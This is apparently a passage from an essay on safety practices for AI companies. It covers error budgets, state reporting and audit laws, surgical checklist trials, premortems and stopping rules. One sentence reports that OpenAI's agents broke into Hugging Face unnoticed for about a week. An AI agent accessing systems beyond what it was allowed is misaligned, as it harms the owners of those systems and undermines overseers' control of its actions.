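Large technology companies already make this kind of agreement about outages. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 130 minutes over 90 days, an allowance engineers call its error budget. If failures use up the budget, the team postpones new features. Leaders can often overrule this, but by custom they must then hold a formal review of what happened, which makes overruling it embarrassing and slow. OpenAI also decided in advance, in a 2026 rule, to pause tests after a severe alert.

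Kroll and colleagues regard error budgets as evidence that software companies can restrain their own urge to launch. The platforms that use error budgets are very reliable, but better equipment may explain part of that record. Nobody has tested this by randomly assigning error budgets to companies.

Error budgets are harder to apply to side effects. A website earns nothing while it is down, so a budget for downtime protects revenue as well as users. A budget for loneliness would need a measure that few companies have, and it might block changes that raise revenue. Kroll and colleagues conclude that when safety conflicts with a company's interests in this way, the commitment to safety has to come from outside the company, for example through regulation.

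### Laws on reporting and audits

Three American states have passed laws that apply to developers of the most capable AI models. The Paypers describes the first two in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the third in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | Start date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
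| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028, the first such requirement in a state law |

Nobody yet knows whether these laws prevent harm. By early December 2026, only California's had taken effect, 11 months earlier. The state's emergency services office is due to publish yearly summaries of the reports it receives, starting in 2027. Those numbers will be hard to interpret because, as with workplace injuries, a rise could mean more incidents or companies reporting more honestly.

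A duty to report an incident does not ensure that anyone notices it. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have helped it find out sooner. The laws should help more with warnings that are already inside a company, because whistleblower protection gives employees somewhere else to take concerns that managers have dismissed. The laws are also aimed at extreme dangers. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition does not cover a feed that makes millions of people slightly unhappier.

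Audits would examine more of a company's work than incident reports do, but they can become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase Kroll and colleagues borrow from the accounting scholar Michael Power. Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators who can publish their findings and do not depend on the developer for money or access. An auditor the company chooses and pays would have less reason to report bad news.

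### A checklist that worked in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist is the clearest example of a remedy that did well in its first test but much less well in wide use. The operating team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm things such as the patient's identity and whether antibiotics have been given.

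In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. Some of the improvement may have had other causes, because the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist and staff knew that researchers were watching.

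Ontario then told its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. This is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with the halving of deaths seen in the eight hospitals.

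The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the checklist had probably failed because staff were not really using it. Hospitals reported following it in nearly all operations, but ticking a box takes less effort than stopping to talk. Three months may also have been too short for habits to change, and Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve because they were safer to begin with.

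A controlled trial suggests that the checklist itself can work. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen and colleagues introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using those still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The results may differ from Ontario's because of how carefully the hospitals introduced the checklist.

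This pattern fits the warning from Kroll and colleagues that managers cannot install a safety culture like an operating system. Whether people can use a safety practice depends on the culture. A nurse whose checklist requires her to speak up may still stay silent in front of a senior surgeon. By the same reasoning, an AI company could adopt premortems, near-miss reports and error budgets without any of them changing a launch.

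Particular practices are still worth testing despite this warning. Researchers learned that the checklist disappointed in Ontario by comparing outcomes before and after its introduction, and the Norwegian trial showed that it could do better. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that whether documentation reduces risk is an empirical question. Because cultures differ, a practice that works in one company may fail in another, so researchers should test a remedy in several organisations and observe whether people actually use it. Deng and colleagues found hardly any controlled experiments on responsible AI in industry.

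### What a rushed team can still do

In a test of premortems under time pressure, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises that required planning. They used a premortem for half the exercises and the army's standard way of checking a plan for the rest. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan. These results are better evidence than a change in confidence because they measure performance. But a foul in a field exercise is obvious at once, unlike most side effects.

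A premortem takes under an hour, so a rushed team can hold one, but it may not have time to act on the results. The game developers came up with nearly 17 ways to prevent failure. If each took two days of work, the list would add about 33 days to the project. A team with one week left would have to ignore most of the list or postpone its launch.

Tools such as Farsight fit a tight schedule for the same reason and have the same limit. A full STPA takes too long for such a schedule. If Google's two engineers worked half-time, their trial took five person-months, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes the method as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* says a team can start with the most serious losses and add others later. For a feed, engineers could probably trace one loss in a few days, as in the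 example above, but they would miss the losses they had put off.

Near-miss reports take minutes to write, but somebody must investigate them, and Repenning's model suggests that busy companies drop this kind of work. Yearly audits do not depend on any one launch date, so a rush is less likely to displace them, but they may come months after a learning system has changed.

Stopping rules should work best under time pressure, provided the company sets them before the rush begins. If the team already takes a weekly measurement and updates pause automatically when it crosses a limit, engineers do not have to find extra time or persuade anyone to pause updates just before a launch. Managers could still raise the limit when it becomes inconvenient, much as NASA waived its own constraint on the shuttle's seals, so the rule should specify who may change it and require them to publish their reasons.
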